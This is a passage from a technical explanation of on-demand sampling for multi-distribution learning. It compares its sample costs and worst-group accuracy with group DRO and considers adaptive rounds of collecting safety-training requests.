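where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of models the learner can choose from. With a fixed dataset, the cost of learning a model, $\log|\mathcal H|$, is multiplied by the number of groups. With on-demand sampling, the learner pays it only once. If $\log|\mathcal H|$ is 10,000, $k$ is 880 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the numerators are about 18,600 and 8.8 million.

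A fixed dataset needs many examples from every group, because nobody knows beforehand which groups will be difficult. A learner that samples on demand can stop drawing from a group once the model does well on it, which may happen partly because of what the model learned from other groups.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, as group DRO does. To update the model, it draws one new example from a group chosen at random according to the weights. Updating the weights takes more examples because it requires an estimate of the loss in every group. The algorithm draws one example from each of the $k$ groups and reuses them for the next $k$ updates, so on average it needs only two new examples per update.

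Haghtalab and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better. The term $k\log(k/\delta)$ is almost unavoidable, so each additional group still requires examples of its own. For a finite set of models, the full guarantee applies to a random mixture of models, and a single classifier that takes their majority vote has a guarantee weaker by a factor of two.

They tested a version of the method on fixed datasets, drawing more examples from groups with high weights instead of multiplying those groups' gradients by the weights. With standard regularization, its worst-group accuracy was 86.4 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 76.9 percent for group DRO, 88.9 percent compared with 41.7 percent on CelebA, and 70.3 percent compared with 66.6 percent on MultiNLI. But with early stopping, its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 43.1 percent, compared with 77.7 percent for group DRO.

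The large gain on CelebA is somewhat surprising, because drawing a group twice as often has the same average effect on an update as doubling its weight. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that reweighting puts too little pressure on the model to improve on its worst groups. These experiments reused existing images and sentences, so they did not test the benefit of collecting new ones.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, also conclude that using data efficiently across many groups requires adaptive sampling throughout training. For safety data, this would mean writing or translating new requests for the cells where the model is doing badly, and having someone check the labels. Doing this after every update would be impractical, but Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, showed that for $k$ groups,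 roughly $\sqrt{k}$ rounds of collection are enough for nearly optimal efficiency. For 880 cells, that is about 30 rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Each round has to add new requests, because redrawing the same ten prompts provides no new information about the cell.
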